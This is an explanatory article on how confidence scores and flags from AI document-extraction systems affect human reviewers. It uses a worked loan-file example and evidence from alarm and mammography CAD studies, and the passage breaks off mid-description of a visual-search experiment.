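# Showing Model Confidence to Reviewers of Machine-Extracted Data, and the Errors Missed in Unflagged Fields

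## How extracted fields are scored, flagged and reviewed

Document extraction software reads papers such as pay stubs, invoices and medical reports, and copies chosen items from them into a database. Each item is called a *field*, such as a borrower's monthly income or the date on an invoice. Lenders, insurers, accountants and drug companies use the software instead of typing the items in by hand. It makes mistakes, so most organizations have people check its work. This checking is still the largest part of the cost of handling a document in most financial institutions, according to *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Singapore bank OCBC.

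To save reviewers effort, many systems give each extracted value a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A review screen can show the score or put a *flag*, such as a highlight or an icon, on every field that scores below a threshold. Flags direct reviewers to doubtful values, but they may also make reviewers less careful with unflagged fields, some of which contain errors. Researchers have looked for both effects in experiments with marked images, highlighted text and displayed scores.

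### One loan file, from scan to record

Suppose a borrower applies for a mortgage and uploads a pay stub, two bank statements and a W-2, the form on which US employers report a year's wages. The lender wants 20 fields from these pages. Its software sends the page images and a list of the fields to a vision-language model, an AI model that accepts images as well as text. Older extraction systems needed training on each kind of form, but these models need only a prompt. In their prompt for invoices, Jin and colleagues described each field in a few words and instructed the model to copy the text exactly as printed, give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every value, and leave out any field absent from the page.

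Models extract most fields correctly, but their accuracy depends on the material. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) tested several models at the software company Cleanlab. On documents full of personal details, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, each filled 97.9% of fields correctly. Yet fewer than half of those documents had every field right, because each contained dozens of fields. On insurance claims, where a single field could have many parts, the same two models got only about 77% of fields right.

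Some systems also record where on the page they found each value, so that a reviewer can look there. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, compute separate confidence scores for the value and its location, since either can be right when the other is wrong. They also note that most extraction systems have neither locations nor confidence scores built in, even as accuracy keeps improving.

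Next the system compares each score with a threshold. A prototype for insurance claims described in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) uses a default threshold of 0.7. At that setting, the system would flag a monthly income scored at 0.62 but not one scored at 0.95. Suppose a lender wants the applicant's monthly income before tax, and the pay stub shows $5,800 before tax and $4,310 after. The system returns $4,310 with a score of 0.95, having read the number correctly but chosen the wrong one. A wrong value that scores above the threshold, and so gets no flag, is a *confident error*.

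Finally, a reviewer opens the file, compares values with the source pages, corrects what is wrong and signs off. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong values that the reviewer finds. It can differ greatly between flagged and unflagged errors, so a single catch rate for the whole file can hide a low rate in one group.

### Where the scores come from

The oldest source is the model's own arithmetic. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and computes a probability for each token given those before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

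$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the answer and *T* the number of tokens. Long answers get low products simply because they are long, so a common correction is to take the *T*-th root of the product (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). An income written in three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 has a product of about 0.85 and a corrected score of about 0.95. Not every provider gives customers token probabilities. Goh and Mueller could not get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when they ran their tests.

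A system can also prompt the model for a confidence score, as in the OCBC prompt. This *stated confidence* works with any model, but the scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

A system can also score a field by agreement. It can run the same extraction several times with some randomness and count how often the same value comes back. Kumar (2026) observes in *Beyond Logprobs* that five runs allow at most six different scores, which is coarse for setting a threshold. The system can instead compare the outputs of two different models or two different prompts. Kumar has one model read each invoice twice, once to fill a given list of fields and once to report whatever stands out on the page. If a value appears only when the model has a field to fill, there is reason to doubt it. Goh and Mueller send the finished output to a checking model five times, under different instructions, and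 average the scores.

Every confidence signal that comes from a single model can be high when the extracted value is wrong. Token probabilities measure how predictable the model's text was, so a model that misreads a smudged scan can still give the wrong digits a high probability. Repeated runs expose only the mistakes that vary from run to run. If the model wrongly takes the after-tax figure every time, the runs agree perfectly. In real cases reported by Jin and colleagues, the model gave the time of printing as the date of issue on one document, with a stated confidence of 0.94, and confused sender and recipient on another at 0.95.

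For this reason, recent systems add evidence from outside the model. They check whether the print is legible, whether a second program reads the same characters, whether the value sits where that field normally appears, and whether the amounts add up. A small statistical model, trained on past extractions known to be right or wrong, then combines the results into one score. In the OCBC system, the combined score was 0.08 for the mistaken date and 0.15 for the mistaken name.

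### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely scores match outcomes. If scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the values scored 0.9 are right. Calibration is a property of the whole set of scores, so a system that gives every value 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though a reviewer cannot use its scores to tell which values are wrong.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank wrong values below right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

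A system can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it scores every field 0.7 and is right on 70% of them, it is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Halving every score in a well-calibrated system ruins the calibration without changing the ranking. If a lender can flag only a fixed number of fields, discrimination determines how many of the flagged fields contain errors. Calibration lets someone read "0.9" as a probability, but whether that helps reviewers is a separate question.

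The model's own signals do poorly at distinguishing correct fields from incorrect ones. Kumar tested them on 267 invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. AUROC was 0.705 for token probabilities, 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.744 for agreement across five runs, compared with 0.928 for a score that combined many kinds of evidence. Jin and colleagues tested newer models on several thousand fields and got AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74 for stated confidence and repeated runs, and above 0.90 for their combined score.

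Jin and colleagues worked out how many fields a bank could accept without review while keeping errors among them to 10% or less. Using the model's own signals, the bank could accept at most 7% of fields. Using the combined score and a second model, it could accept between 49% and 72%, depending on the documents. These were hard tests, in which the models extracted only 52% to 64% of fields correctly, and a 10% error rate would be far too high for a lender. Kumar's headline figure is 99.1% accuracy among the most confident 80% of fields. That is not possible, because it would require about 79% of all the fields in the test to be correct, and only 73.3% were.

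There is no consensus on which single-model signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favors stated confidence, another that favors token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favors agreement. It also shows that the best signal can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. A buyer therefore learns little from being told only that a product "has confidence scores."

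### Displaying the number, displaying a flag, and routing

Once a score exists, an organization can use it in quite different ways.

An extraction tool can show reviewers the confidence score itself. ServiceNow's *Confidence scores* describes a product, now being retired, that puts a percentage next to each suggested value and in places colors it green from 76% up, yellow from 50% to 75%, and red below that. A reviewer who sees 78% on one field and 99% on another has to decide what the difference means.

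A review interface can display a flag, which reduces the score to a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.7, values scored 0.71 and 0.99 look identical. The threshold, which a reviewer may never see, determines which fields look doubtful.

A system can also use the scores for routing, which means deciding what a person checks. The file-storage company Box advises developers to compare each field's score with a threshold and send low-scoring fields to a review queue. MuleSoft's *Reviewing Processed Documents* describes routing whole documents, where one low-scoring field is enough to queue the entire document. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, treats routing as a contract under which the system accepts fields without review as long as the error rate among them stays below an agreed limit. *Routing only* means that the scores determine which fields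 are checked, but the reviewer never sees the scores.

Under field-by-field routing, an error with a high confidence score goes straight into the record, and no reviewer can catch it unless the lender also samples accepted fields. On a screen with flags, the reviewer still has the field in view and may notice the error. However, flags can cause *attentional narrowing*, in which reviewers check unflagged items less closely than they would if nothing were flagged. Displaying the score can also lead to *overreliance*, which is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, because a reviewer may trust a high score.

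### Two review screens

Thomson Reuters' *Tax form coverage and source document automation* describes the company's tax software, which reads W-2s, interest and dividend statements, and prior-year returns. Many of these documents also appear in loan files. In the Ready to Review product, the preparer sees the source document beside the extracted data, with highlights showing where each value came from and "Needs Verification" flags on certain fields. According to Thomson Reuters' *Low confidence data and Action Needed items*, the preparer should go to the flagged field, look at the source, verify or correct the value, and save. Before finalizing the return, the preparer must also address an "Action Needed" list, which includes low-confidence values, missing information and incomplete sections.

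The company's SurePrep product directs reviewers more firmly to uncertain fields. According to Thomson Reuters' *Reviewing data in Verification*, fields the text-recognition software is certain about are green and uncertain ones are yellow. The screen opens with the cursor on the first uncertain field, and pressing Enter moves it to the next. The color key describes both green and yellow fields as requiring verification, but a later line says only that the reviewer "can also" verify the green ones by hand. A reviewer who keeps pressing Enter will visit every yellow field and skip the green ones.

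Oracle's Consolidated Intake does a similar job for drug safety, turning adverse-event reports (emails, faxes and forms that describe possible harm from a medicine) into cases. It uses scores in all three ways. It uses them for routing, since the product's user guide lists low-confidence data among the reasons a record gets a "Review Record" task (Oracle, 2026). Inside the record, a "Quality Check" panel marks each low-confidence item with an icon. Oracle's *Work with Low Confidence data* explains that the reviewer clicks "Verify" to accept the value or edits the field to reject it. To see the scores themselves, the reviewer opens an expanded view, which Oracle's *Use the Extraction Viewer to review extracted data* describes. That viewer also has a switch that colors every extracted value in the source document, doubtful or not, which at least lets the reviewer go through everything.

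Oracle also cautions on its pages: "Please review the output thoroughly before use." But its panel is built around the items that need attention, and a reviewer can clear all of them without reading the rest of the form. The same is true of the "Action Needed" list in the tax product. The quickest way through either product is therefore to go from one flag to the next, though this doesn't prove that reviewers skip unflagged fields.

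### The example: 1,000 loan files

These numbers are invented for illustration. A system extracts 20 fields from each of a lender's 1,000 loan files and gets 400 of the 20,000 fields wrong. It flags 1,000 fields, of which 240 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Right | 760 | 18,840 | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

*Flag recall* is the share of all wrong values that are flagged, here 240 of 400, or 60%. The other 160 are confident errors. The overall error rate of 2% is close to the best result that Goh and Mueller measured, so this is a fairly good system working on fairly easy documents.

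About one flagged field in four is wrong, so reviewers who check flags often find errors. Among the unflagged fields, the error rate is 160 in 19,000, or 0.84%, so a reviewer has to read about 119 of them to find one mistake. With one flag per file on average, that is the unflagged fields of about six files. Errors may not be spread evenly, because Gurram found that results for fields in the same document tend to be correlated. If that holds for loan files, a reviewer could see a long run of clean files and then several errors in one.

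Unflagged fields are nearly always right, as a reviewer may learn from experience, but they still hold 160 of the 400 errors, or 40%. If the lender sends only flagged fields to its staff, they can correct at most the other 240. If staff see whole files with the flags showing, the result depends on how many errors they find in each group of fields, and flags may raise the catch rate in one group while lowering it in the other.

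## When flags help and when they harm: the argument step by step

The worry about flags is that reviewers who see them will miss more errors in total than reviewers who see none. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Reviewers check flagged fields more closely than they would without flags.
2. They check unflagged fields less closely than they would without flags.
3. Some wrong values carry no flag.
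4. The extra errors that reviewers miss in unflagged fields outnumber the extra errors that they catch in flagged ones.

Some wrong values carry no flag, including 160 of the 400 errors in the loan example. Experiments can test whether flags make reviewers check flagged fields more closely and unflagged fields less closely. But even if both effects are real, they show only that flags shift attention toward flagged fields and away from unflagged ones, some of which are wrong. A lender might welcome that shift, since flagged fields are far more likely to be wrong. Flags do net harm only if the additional errors missed in unflagged fields outweigh the additional errors caught in flagged ones.

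### The break-even point

Let *r* be flag recall, *g* the rise in the catch rate for flagged errors when reviewers can see the flags, and *l* the fall in the catch rate for unflagged errors. Flagged errors make up a share *r* of the total, so the gain adds *r·g* to the overall catch rate. Unflagged errors make up the remaining 1 − *r*, so the loss subtracts (1 − *r*)·*l*. The overall change is

$$\Delta = r\,g - (1-r)\,l$$

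which is positive only if

$$r > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, flags help as long as they cover more than half of the errors. If the loss is twice the gain, they have to cover more than two thirds.

Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 80% of errors when they see no flags. With flags, they catch 91% of the errors in flagged fields, up 11 points, and 69% of those in unflagged fields, down 11 points. The rates and the loan files are hypothetical.

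| | Errors | Missed without flags | Missed with flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 240 | 48 | 21.6 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 32 | 49.6 |
| Total | 400 | 80 | 71.2 |

Flags help here, reducing total misses from 80 to about 71. But misses in unflagged fields rise from 32 to about 50, going from 40% to 70% of all misses. If the lender audited only flagged fields, it would see misses fall by more than half and greatly overestimate how much the flags help.

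The result is easy to reverse. If the loss were 22 points instead of 11, reviewers would miss about 89 errors, more than they missed without flags. They would also miss about 89 if both changes stayed at 11 points but flag recall were 40%.

Careful reviewers have less to gain from flags and more to lose. A reviewer who already catches 80% of errors can improve by at most 20 points on flagged errors but can get worse by up to 80 points on the rest. In the extreme case, where this reviewer catches every flagged error and reads nothing else, break-even recall equals the unaided catch rate of 80%. In the loan example, misses would then double to 160. For a reviewer who catches only 30% of errors unaided, break-even recall in the extreme case is 30%.

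The gain also depends on which errors the system flags. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter about software that marks suspicious places on breast X-rays, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues point out that a tool can't reduce readers' errors if it gives correct advice only on cases they would have got right anyway. If the system gives low scores mostly to smudged digits that any reviewer would question, *g* will be small however high the recall is.

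The same chapter describes the overall effect of such a tool as a weighted sum of its effects on different kinds of case and reader. The formula above is the simplest version, with two kinds of error. In one British trial, opposite effects canceled out, so the average showed no effect. An experiment on flags therefore needs to report *g* and *l* separately. A lender can then combine them using its own flag recall, which may be quite different from the recall in the experiment.

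The formula gives all errors equal weight, and it leaves out the harm done when a reviewer sees a flag on a correct value and changes it to a wrong one. In the loan example, 760 correct values are flagged, so this could happen many times.

### Three ways to miss an unflagged error

In the pay stub example, the system entered, with high confidence, the after-tax figure as the monthly income. A reviewer could miss this error in at least three ways.

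The reviewer may never look at an unflagged field. If the Enter key jumps from one flagged field to the next, the reviewer skips the fields between them without deciding to. False flags can make this worse. Readers of breast X-rays often complain that false marks are distracting, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that time spent on those marks leaves less for the rest of the image.

A reviewer may also doubt a field's value, then take the missing flag as evidence that the value is right. The handbook chapter describes X-ray readers doing this with ambiguous shapes, although the software's label carried a warning against dropping a finding just because the device had not marked it. The chapter notes that such a warning works only on readers who know they are doing this. A reader who expects the software's marks may also settle on a provisional "nothing here" more easily than one working alone.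 The final decision then depends on the marks, even though they never change the reader's mind.

Finally, the reviewer may stop too early. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, sets out a standard model of how long people take to search among *N* objects. If each object takes time *t* to inspect and responding takes time *a*, then finding a single target takes on average

$$T = a + \frac{tN}{2}$$

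because people stop when they find it, usually about halfway through. If there is no target, they inspect everything, and the time is *a* + *tN*. With a cue that is always right, they inspect one object, and the time is *a* + *t*. Leaving *a* aside, at 10 seconds a field a full check of 20 fields takes 200 seconds, a search that ends at the first error averages about 100, and a visit to one flagged field takes 10. Only the full check is adequate for a loan file, because the reviewer doesn't know how many errors it contains. But once the reviewer has dealt with the flag, the file can feel finished.

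These mechanisms need different remedies. Requiring reviewers to open every field stops them from skipping any, but they can still take a missing flag as a sign that the field is correct. To prevent that, the software could hide its flags until the reviewer has made a first judgment. Alberdi and colleagues propose something similar for X-rays, though they expect busy readers to find it cumbersome.

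Catch rates alone make it hard to tell which mechanism caused a miss. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) considered whether readers didn't finish searching or reinterpreted something they had already seen, and their data fit either explanation. Eye tracking would help because it can show whether a reader ever looked at the place.

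Attentional narrowing is also easy to confuse with two other problems. One is complacency, a general loss of vigilance when a machine is helping. Complacent reviewers catch fewer errors in both flagged and unflagged fields, while narrowing lowers the catch rate only in unflagged fields. The handbook chapter also cites the psychologist Neville Moray's complaint that calling this "complacency" blames the operator for what is often a fault in the tool.

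The other explanation is what radiologists call satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality misses a second. A reviewer who spots a wrong date without any software's help may relax and overlook the wrong income further down. To separate this effect from narrowing, an experimenter could flag a correct value in a file that also has an unflagged error. A reviewer who checks that flag finds no error, so satisfaction of search can't explain a higher miss rate afterward. The 2004 X-ray study offers a similar clue, because the largest drop came on images with no marks.

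### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Psychologists who study warning systems distinguish *compliance*, which is acting as though there is a problem when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is acting as though all is well when it doesn't. For a reviewer, compliance means checking a flagged field, and reliance means passing over an unflagged one. Broadly, *g* comes from compliance and *l* from reliance.

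Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed the distinction after an experiment in which students monitored a simulated production process using a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warning was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end. They found these hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information they were judging, as a highlight on a field does. Meyer later developed the distinction into a general framework in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

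Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and missed problems affect only reliance. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance whether their alert would make errors, and of which kind.

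Students whose alert missed most failures went along with it only 5% of the time when it wrongly stayed silent. Their vigilance made their tracking worse than that of the group with a perfect alert. When their alert did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the perfect-alert group.

False alarms hurt performance more. Students who had many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm. Their tracking was also worse while the alert was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. They didn't need to, because this alert never missed a failure. They also distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than students with no alert. Each group had only eight people, but an earlier eye-tracking study had a similar result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, frequent false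 alarms made drone pilots look at the gauges more.

On this evidence, a lender whose flags are mostly false might see a small *g* and also a small *l*, because reviewers would stop trusting the system. Other work suggests the opposite about reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while watching a traffic display for possible collisions, helped by an alert that was right only about three quarters of the time. The alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in another, where its threshold for sounding was lower. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alert but steered better, which suggests that they trusted its silence more. Alberdi and colleagues expect the same of X-ray readers, because when most marks are false,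 a reader learns more from an unmarked image than from a marked one.

The difference may lie in what the researchers varied. Dixon and colleagues added false alarms to an alert that missed nothing either way. Wickens and Colcombe changed the threshold, so false alarms rose as misses fell. The threshold in an extraction system works the same way. If the lender raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, the system flags more fields and flag recall goes up. But a larger share of the flags will probably be false, which could reduce *g*. Unflagged fields also become less likely to contain errors, which could encourage reviewers to skip them and so increase *l*. Higher recall therefore doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate. Wickens and Colcombe also tried an alert with a middle level for "maybe," like the yellow band in some extraction products, and found no benefit over the version without it.

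### Early experiments with cued targets

Military research on helmet displays shows directly whether pointing at one thing makes people miss another, which none of these alarm studies does. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them military personnel, search for targets in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. A simulated helmet display used an arrow to point to every tank and half of the land mines, but never to soldiers or to the nuclear device that appeared in one trial in ten. The researchers gave the device higher contrast than the other targets, placed it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

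The arrow helped people find the targets it pointed to, but it also made them more likely to miss the nuclear device beside a cued tank than beside an uncued soldier. This supports the premise that unmarked items get less scrutiny, even an item as conspicuous and important as the device.

However, each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so someone who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it could not go on to find the device. Some of the effect may therefore come from this forced early stopping. Reassurance from a missing arrow probably played little part, since the arrow never pointed to nuclear devices. Reassurance could matter a good deal with flagged fields, because any field can be flagged and the absence of a flag is therefore informative.

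*Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) varied how reliable the cues were. Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were right either always or 75% of the time. Again, they helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues, which fits the idea that *g* and *l* both grow with trust. If so, a lender can't easily get one without the other. Participants still trusted the unreliable cues too much. According to Warden, they accepted a wrongly cued object as the target 40% of the time.

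Newer evidence for the loss is weaker. Warden ran three experiments, on a wide desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. Participants looked for a routine object, which usually had a cue, and for an explosive device, which appeared occasionally and never had a cue. Unlike the 1998 participants, they had to find the routine object even when the device was present, so they had a reason to keep searching. Cues made the routine search much faster and more accurate. In all three experiments, people missed the device somewhat more often when the routine object had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with the data pooled (*p* = .14). The 95% confidence interval for the change in the miss rate ran from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 10, so the results are consistent with no loss or with one nearly as large as the 11 points in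 the loan example.

### When checking less is the right choice

A defender of flags can accept that reviewers look less closely at unflagged fields and argue that they should. In the loan example, checking a flagged field is about 28 times as likely to turn up an error as checking an unflagged one. A missing flag also lowers the chance that a value is wrong from 2% to 0.84%, so a reviewer who ignores it discards information. Alberdi and colleagues similarly argue that telling X-ray readers to disregard missing marks could be "normatively incorrect," meaning that it prescribes worse decisions than the readers could otherwise make.

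Whether an unflagged field deserves a check depends on costs. Let *p* be the chance that the value is wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer who checks it will notice, *C* the cost of a missed error and *k* the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,C > k$$

With *q* at 80%, an unflagged field in the loan example is worth checking if a missed error costs more than about 150 times as much as a check. For a flagged field, the threshold is about 5 times. If a check takes 20 seconds of a reviewer's time and costs 20 cents, the lender should have unflagged fields checked if a missed error would cost more than about $30. A misspelled street name might cost less than that, but a wrong monthly income would probably cost more, because it can change whether the borrower qualifies.

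So the objection holds for some fields but not others, and a reviewer can't tell which from a flag based on confidence alone. The cost of errors can also change whether flags help overall. In the loan example, reviewers with flags catch about 26 more flagged errors and miss about 18 more unflagged ones. If the unflagged errors cost on average more than one and a half times as much as the flagged ones, the lender loses money even though its records contain fewer errors.

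The argument from limited time is also weaker when flags are rare. If a file has 20 fields and an average of one flag, a reviewer could give the flagged field full attention and still have time to read the other 19 as carefully as before. If the catch rate for those 19 falls by 11 points, lack of time is probably not the main reason.

The objection also fails if reviewers overestimate how many errors the flags catch. Suppose the lender's reviewers believe flag recall is 95% when it is really 60%. They would expect 20 errors among the unflagged fields of the 1,000 files, but there are 160. Even if they weighed costs and risks perfectly, they could still check far too little because of that mistaken belief.

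Reviewers may have trouble correcting such a belief from experience. In the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, the software missed 20 of 30 cancers, a much higher share than in the sets the same readers had seen earlier. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterward, four thought the share was unchanged. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer seemed distracting.

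Dixon and colleagues point out that false alarms are usually easier to notice than misses. A reviewer who opens a flagged field and finds a correct value knows that the flag was false. An error in an unflagged field stays hidden unless someone rechecks the file, so reviewers see evidence of false flags but almost none of missed errors. The lender can provide that evidence by having someone fully check a random sample of unflagged fields and telling reviewers how many were wrong.

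## Marked images: what readers miss where there is no mark

Researchers have studied this question mostly with images, especially breast X-rays (mammograms), on which *computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious places. A marked cancer corresponds to a flagged error in a loan file, and an unmarked cancer corresponds to a confident error. Experimenters know where every target is, so they can count how many marked and unmarked targets people miss and compare those counts with the misses of people who see no marks. These comparisons measure the gain *g* and the loss *l* directly.

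### Searching for letters with and without marks

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) ran two such experiments, reported in *When and why might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* They tracked the eyes of 47 lay people as they searched for a letter T among Ls against a noisy background. Some participants saw no marks, while others had a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

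In one experiment with hard-to-find letters, people whose images had no marks found 81% of the targets. People whose images had marks found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. Both groups took about the same time, so those with marks weren't simply hurrying. Their eye movements show that they spent more of their time on the marked areas and searched less of the rest of the image.

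Drew told the radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the gain on marked targets roughly balanced the loss on unmarked ones. The loss per target was larger, at 25 percentage points against a gain of 16. But three quarters of the targets were marked, and weighting by that share gives an overall catch rate of about 87%, up from 81%. By the break-even formula, these marks raise the overall catch rate if they cover more than about 61% of the targets.

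The flags in the loan example cover 60% of the errors, almost exactly the break-even point. If the lender's reviewers behaved like these participants, they would miss about 78 of the 400 errors with flags and 76 without, so the flags would mainly change which errors they missed.

### Which experiment a form resembles

In the other experiment, the items were easy to see but hard to identify. People who saw marked images did not miss a significantly larger share of the unmarked targets than people who saw images without marks.

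A form with fixed fields looks more like this experiment. The reviewer can easily find the income field, because it is in the same place on every screen. The hard part is judging whether $4,310 is the right figure. If this difference between finding and judging is what matters, flags are less risky for a lender than the letter search suggests.

Data review only partly resembles the letter search. Looking closely at a letter gives a searcher all the evidence, but looking closely at $4,310 on the screen tells a reviewer almost nothing, because a wrong value can look as plausible as a right one. The reviewer has to find the figure on the pay stub and compare the two. In the letter search, people with marks cut back on effortful inspection of unmarked areas, and checking a field against its source also takes effort.

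Much therefore depends on the review screen. Checking is mostly identification if the screen shows each value beside a cropped image of its source, but it becomes a search if the reviewer has to find the figure in a long bank statement. It is also a search when the system has wrongly left a field blank, since the missing value could be anywhere in the file. The experiment that found no significant harm was also small, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

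### Professional readers and unmarked cancers

The best-known evidence from professionals is the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which the software missed 20 of 30 cancers. Twenty British film readers, 12 of them radiologists, examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks available and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They recalled so few of the women with cancer that the researchers suspected the cases were unusually hard. To check, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same films without the software.

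| Share of cancers correctly recalled | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---:|---:|
| CAD marked the cancer (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| CAD marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| CAD marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

On images the software left unmarked, readers using it recalled less than half as many of the cancers as readers without it, but they were right about normal images more often (94% compared with 88%). Both results fit the idea that the absence of marks reassured them.

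The comparison has serious weaknesses. The researchers planned the unaided test only after seeing the results of the first test, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The groups differed in their make-up, although the unaided group did better despite having only six radiologists. The researchers also concluded that six of the 30 cancers probably didn't show up on the films, based on comments from six experienced readers who reviewed all 30 after being told where each cancer was.

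Without those six, the readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and the readers without it recalled 54%. The difference is still statistically significant, but it is based on only five cancers. For cancers that the software marked only in the wrong place, the rates were 55% with CAD and 67% without it.

The row for correctly marked cancers gives a rough idea of how much the groups differed apart from any effect of the software. Correct marks should help readers, if they have any effect, yet the readers who had them scored nine points lower. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a general tendency in this group to recall fewer women, the same tendency would account for nine of the 21 points lost on unmarked cancers, leaving about 12 that could be due to the software. If correct marks did help, the groups differed by more than nine points, and the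 software accounted for less than 12 points of the loss.

The test set also had a high proportion of cases on which the software failed. The 20 readers had got to know the software in an earlier trial, where it missed only about 30% of the cancers in each set, and nobody told them it would miss more this time. This makes the study a poor guide to ordinary screening, but lenders can face the same problem. Pay stubs from a new payroll company, or an update to the extraction model, could sharply lower flag recall while reviewers kept trusting the flags as before.

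### When errors are rare

Half of the images in that study contained a cancer, whereas in real screening fewer than one in 100 do. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without software. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested whether marks reduce or increase these misses. They pasted a picture of a cancer into normal mammograms and taught young adults with no medical training to spot it.

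In one experiment, 24 people each went through 5,000 images, 100 of which contained cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, appeared elsewhere in 20, and was absent from the other 20. Participants knew that the box would probably surround any cancer present, but that it could be wrong.

People shown boxes missed 5.6% of the cancers inside a box, 14.8% when the box was elsewhere on the image and 25.8% when there was no box. In a separate experiment without boxes, a different group of 24 people missed 10.2%. The higher miss rate on images without a box was statistically significant. Across all 100 cancers, people shown boxes missed about 11.5%, slightly more than people who never saw one. But when half of the images contained a cancer, people missed hardly any, with or without a box.

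The share of wrong fields in the loan example is also 2%, so a reviewer who treats each field as a separate yes-or-no question is in much the same position as these participants. A reviewer who thinks about whole files meets errors more often, because the 400 errors are spread over 1,000 files.

A file with no flags corresponds to an image with no box. If the lender's 1,000 flags fell at random, about 36% of the files would have none. Kunar and colleagues found the highest miss rate on images with no box, and so did Alberdi and colleagues.

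But this pattern didn't hold in a harder version of the task, where the target could be any of four cancers or four harmless masses. At the same low rate of cancer, people missed 3% of cancers inside a box, 24% when the box was elsewhere and 16% when the image had no box. A group that never saw boxes missed 20%. The boxes seem to have cut misses by half overall, without raising them much in any of the three cases.

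Part of the reason is that people in the group shown boxes reported masses far more readily, and anyone who says "yes" more often will miss fewer targets. On images with no mass, they wrongly reported one 47% of the time when a box was present and 32% of the time when it wasn't, compared with 13% in the group that never saw boxes. A loan file reviewer who reported errors this readily would change many correct values, which the lender is unlikely to consider an improvement.

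The harder task also showed that a mark can affect how people judge a mass they have already found. Participants who found a mass had to say whether it was cancerous. Of the cancers they found, they correctly judged 74% to be cancerous on images with no box, but only 60% when a box marked a different area. Some people apparently took the software's failure to mark a mass as a sign that it was harmless, much as professional X-ray readers have done with ambiguous shapes.

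### Giving up the search early

One explanation for such losses is that a conspicuous mark makes people stop searching sooner. Moher had shown earlier that this can happen even with a bright object that is never the target. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked whether marks that are sometimes useful have the same effect, and whether the effect depends on how reliable the marks are.

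The analysis included 163 people, most of them recruited online, who searched for a T among Ls in visual noise. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. For a second group, a red circle surrounded the T on 75% of the images that had one and an L on the other 25%. For a third group, the proportions were reversed. Both groups that saw circles were told only that a circle would sometimes surround the target, so they had to learn from experience how reliable it was.

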